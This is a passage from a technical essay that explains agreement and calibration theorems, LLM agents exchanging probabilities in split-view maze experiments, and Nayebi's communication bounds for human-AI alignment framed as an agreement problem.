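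Collina and colleagues also give a procedure that makes any predictive model conversation-calibrated, whatever the doctor says and however the outcomes arise. The model makes the first prediction. For each later round, and for each range in which the doctor's last number might fall, the procedure keeps a separate record of outcomes and chooses predictions that keep that record calibrated. It does not use the patient's data again. If the doctor says 80%, the reply depends only on the outcomes of earlier patients for whom the doctor said about 80% in the same round. The theorem also requires the doctor to be conversation-calibrated, which the procedure cannot ensure.

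Conversation calibration is a weaker requirement than the usual assumptions, because a Bayesian with a correct prior satisfies it in the long run, whoever the other party is. Collina and colleagues recover Aaronson's theorem as a special case. If the cases are independent draws from a known distribution, all conversations have the same statistical properties, so a guarantee about most conversations becomes a probabilistic guarantee about a single one. Without such a distribution, the guarantee applies to a long series of cases but not to any particular case in it.

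The parties can also exchange recommended actions instead of probabilities. They agree when each thinks the other's recommendation is within ε of the best available action, where actions are valued from 0 to 1. Reaching agreement takes at most about 1/(εδ) rounds, however many possible outcomes there are.

### What does the work of the prior

In Aumann's proof, both posteriors must equal p(A | P), the shared prior's probability for the event given the common-knowledge cell. In the calibration theorem, the observed frequency takes the place of p(A | P). If the doctor's number and the model's number are both accurate for the same group of patients, both equal the frequency of the disease in that group, so they equal each other. The two people with different coin priors could not both be accurate over many coins, because after one head and one tail, the next toss cannot land heads both half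 the time and three-quarters of the time.

The parties can therefore begin with any opinions, or without a well-defined prior, but they have to observe the same outcomes and agree on what they were. This limits where the method applies. Hanson's two astronomers will never see a series of universes, some open and some closed, so calibration on their question is meaningless. They could practise on questions with known answers and apply the same corrections to the unanswerable one. But they would have to assume that the questions are alike in the relevant way, which they can't test using past answers. Two forecasters with identical, perfect records may still disagree about which new questions those records apply to, a disagreement that a common prior would rule out.

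Some outcomes are only partly observable. A doctor who orders a treatment learns how the patient did with it, but not how the patient would have done without it. The protocol's version for actions assumes that both parties learn enough to work out how good every available action would have been.

Changing conditions are less of a problem in theory, because Collina and colleagues make no assumption about where the cases come from. Their theorem holds as long as outcomes keep arriving and both parties remain calibrated. However, calibration is an average over the whole record. Suppose an event happens in 90 of the first 100 cases and 50 of the next 100. A forecaster who says 70% every time is perfectly calibrated over the 200 cases, yet every forecast was 20 percentage points away from the rate at the time. And if outcomes stop arriving when conditions change, nothing ensures that corrections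 learned earlier still fit.

### When agreement also pools information

Calibrated parties can agree without having learned anything from each other. For example, two people who each see a different coin can both give probability 1/2 that the coins match. In *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) study when the agreed prediction is as good as one made from both parties' facts.

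They consider rules for making predictions, some of which use only Alice's facts, some only Bob's, and some both. They then strengthen conversation calibration by requiring that, over the cases in which Bob says v after hearing v′, no rule that uses only Bob's facts predicts better than v does. Alice has to meet the same requirement with the rules that use only her facts. Ordinary conversation calibration is the special case in which each rule always predicts a single fixed number.

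The result also depends on a "weak learning" condition. In any population where some joint rule predicts better than the best constant, some rule that uses only Alice's facts or only Bob's must also beat that constant, even if only slightly. Under this condition, the conversation's final predictions are at least as accurate in the long run as the best joint rule's.

To see why, suppose the parties have reached predictions that meet both of their requirements, but some joint rule is more accurate. The joint rule must then be more accurate on some group of cases that all received the same prediction, v. Since v is constant within that group, the weak learning condition implies that Alice or Bob has a rule of their own that is more accurate than v there, which contradicts the strengthened requirement.

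The coins fail the condition because a joint rule predicts perfectly whether they match, while neither person can do better than 1/2 alone. Rules that add up weighted measurements satisfy it if the weights are bounded, because when the sum of Alice's part and Bob's part tends to rise with the outcome, at least one of the parts must too. Two parties can therefore match the best such rule for their combined data while exchanging only predictions. The same holds for Bayesians with a correct common prior, whatever that prior is.

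The conversation itself is necessary, because in one case Collina and colleagues describe, no way of combining Alice's and Bob's best separate predictions is as accurate as the best formula for their combined data. They also show that whenever the weak learning condition fails, there are cases in which both parties meet their requirements and a joint rule still does better.

### Exchanging probabilities or actions

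Shi and colleagues applied these ideas to language models. The puzzle in which Alice and Bob agree on the wrong action comes from a family of problems that they call chained parities. Three facts, b₁, b₂ and b₃, are each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Alice knows b₁ and b₃, and Bob knows b₂. One of two actions is right, and the chance that it is action 1 is

1/2 + 0.20 b₁ + 0.15 b₁b₂ + 0.10 b₁b₂b₃.

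If they exchange probabilities, Alice first states 70% or 30%, which reveals b₁. If she says 70%, Bob replies 85% or 55%, which reveals b₂, and Alice can then calculate the exact chance. If they exchange only recommendations, Alice's recommendation depends only on b₁ and Bob always repeats it, so she never learns b₂.

| b₂ | b₃ | Chance that action 1 is right, if b₁ is +1 | Better action | Action chosen by exchanging recommendations |
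|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 95% | 1 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | 75% | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 65% | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | +1 | 45% | 0 | 1 |

The four rows are equally likely, and the pattern is the same with the actions reversed if b₁ is −1. Exchanging recommendations therefore leads to the action less likely to be right a quarter of the time, and exchanging probabilities never does. This lowers the chance of choosing the right action only from 72.5% to 70%, because the mistake happens only when the two actions are nearly equally likely to be right.

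The advantage depends on speakers reporting their confidence honestly. Shi and colleagues consider a speaker who misstates their confidence and also leans towards the other party's last number. Suppose Alice has said 70%, and Bob moves his own probability halfway to 50%, then adds nine-tenths of the difference between Alice's number and 50%, which is 18 percentage points. His 55% becomes 70.5% and his 85% becomes 85.5%. If Alice knows that an honest Bob would say either 55% or 85%, she will take 70.5% for a distorted 85%, because it is slightly closer to 85% than to 55%, and draw the wrong conclusion about b₂.

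Bob's distorted numbers still differ from each other, so someone with enough past outcomes could discover that when Bob says 70.5% after Alice says 70%, the true probability is 55%. Shi and colleagues prove that a correction based on the speaker's number and the previous number recovers the true probability for any distortion that keeps different probabilities distinct. This correction applies conversation calibration without changing the speaker.

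The researchers tested the correction on the mazes in which each agent sees half the map. Each maze was a six-by-six grid with a single solution, and the agents exchanged messages before every move. For the first agents, the researchers trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, on the task. Over four rounds, the agents' success rose steadily when they exchanged probabilities but not when they exchanged moves. Distorting the probabilities made success collapse. A correction that used both the current and the previous reported probability restored almost all of it, even when the distortion included a pull towards the previous speaker.

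The researchers then gave four OpenAI models ten attempts at each of 30 mazes. Uncorrected probabilities helped only GPT-4.1-mini, and only a little. After four rounds, every model's average success was at least twice as high with a correction learned from 100 other mazes as with the uncorrected probabilities. Success was still far below that of the small transformers, which had learned from mazes of the same kind.

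Part of the improvement had little to do with communicating uncertainty. The mazes ran from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. The researchers tried a crude rule that replaced any preference for up or left with equal chances of down and right. For GPT-5.4-nano, this rule worked about as well as the learned correction. For GPT-5, the learned correction did slightly better after several rounds, which suggests that it conveyed more than the mazes' direction. The crude rule also shows how a correction can fail when conditions change, since it would make matters worse in mazes that ran the other way.

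Another way to obtain probabilities is to sample a model's answer ten times and count how often each answer appears. This improved on stated probabilities for GPT-4.1-mini but not for GPT-5.4-nano, whose sampled answers were often far too uniform. So the probabilities most useful to a partner are not always the ones closest to a model's own output distribution.

### Constructing a common prior

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes that each agent has a prior but allows the priors to differ. The paper treats alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, as a problem of agreement. N agents, some human and some AI, must agree on M objectives, such as how helpful or harmful a response is. Each objective has a value between 0 and 1 in each of up to D states. Agents agree when their expectations of every objective are within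 ε of each other with probability greater than 1 − δ.

Nayebi adapts Hellman's prior distance to measure how far apart two agents start. If their priors are p₁ and p₂, the distance is

ν = min over p of (Σ |p₁(s) − p(s)| + Σ |p₂(s) − p(s)|),

where each sum covers all the states. This is the smallest total change that would give both agents the same prior p, and it equals Σ |p₁(s) − p₂(s)|. If one agent gives rain a probability of 0.5 and the other gives it 0.9, ν is 0.8. Unlike Hellman's distance, this one is zero only if the agents' actual priors are the same.

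In Nayebi's procedure, the agents announce their expectations and rule out states incompatible with what they hear. After each round, a linear program searches for a distribution that could be a common prior for everyone's current posteriors. When it finds one, all the agents adopt it and continue with Aaronson's protocol.

The search becomes easier as the agents' information becomes finer. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, uses a 2012 theorem by Hellman and Samet, which guarantees that two agents' posteriors have a common prior when the total number of cells in their partitions equals the number of states plus the number of common-knowledge cells. Gul's example about rain has four cells, four states and one common-knowledge cell, so it is one cell short. If agent 2 could tell t from c, there would be five cells and no loop of states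 around which the ratios could conflict.

Nayebi's upper bound on the number of messages is of the order of

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

The first term covers finding common priors, and the second covers reaching agreement afterwards. Doubling the number of objectives doubles the first term and multiplies the second by 8. Doubling the number of agents multiplies the first by 4 and the second by 128. Unlike Aaronson's bound, this one grows with the number of states, and 30 yes-or-no facts make more than a billion states.

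The proof of the upper bound has a gap. It assumes that as long as two agents disagree, some message will surprise one of them and rule out a state. This can fail without a common prior, because agents with different priors and no private information can exchange their probabilities forever without ruling anything out. For two agents, reaching the number of cells in Hellman and Samet's theorem would mean that their combined information identifies the true state. They cannot learn from conversation what neither of them knows, so resolving some disagreements would require new evidence, such as the outcomes that Collina and colleagues' parties observe.

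Nayebi also gives a lower bound. For some objectives and priors, agents need to exchange at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits, however much computing power they have. Nayebi concludes that trying to give AI systems every human value would be impractical, and that people should first agree on a short list. The hard case in the 2025 proof has a common prior, so agents can need this many bits even when their priors are the same. Differences between priors do affect the bound for a narrower class of protocols, in which each bit can shift the agents' beliefs only by a limited amount. That bound is on the order of MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)), so the number of states matters only if ν is greater than zero.

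The N² in the general bound is doubtful. The 2025 proof adds up the communication required for every pair of agents, but a single message can serve many pairs. In the proof's example, each agent holds one number and the objective depends on their sum. Everyone could send their number to one agent, who could send back the total, and total communication would grow only slightly faster than N. The proof's argument that more objectives require more communication does not depend on adding over pairs.

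Nayebi assumes that an AI system has a prior over a finite set of states for each objective, updates by conditioning, and knows every other agent's information partition. For agents with limited computing power, Nayebi replaces that knowledge with the ability to sample from any other agent's prior, including a person's. The resulting upper bound on time grows exponentially with the number of states. Even two agents with a common prior and very loose standards of agreement could need more steps than there are atoms in the universe.

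Nayebi defends these assumptions as a best case, arguing that whatever is hard for ideal Bayesians will be harder for real systems. This reasoning applies to agents who have only their priors and one another's messages. A language model whose answers fit no single distribution does not meet the first assumption, but a program can still use outcomes to correct the model's stated probabilities, as Shi and colleagues did.
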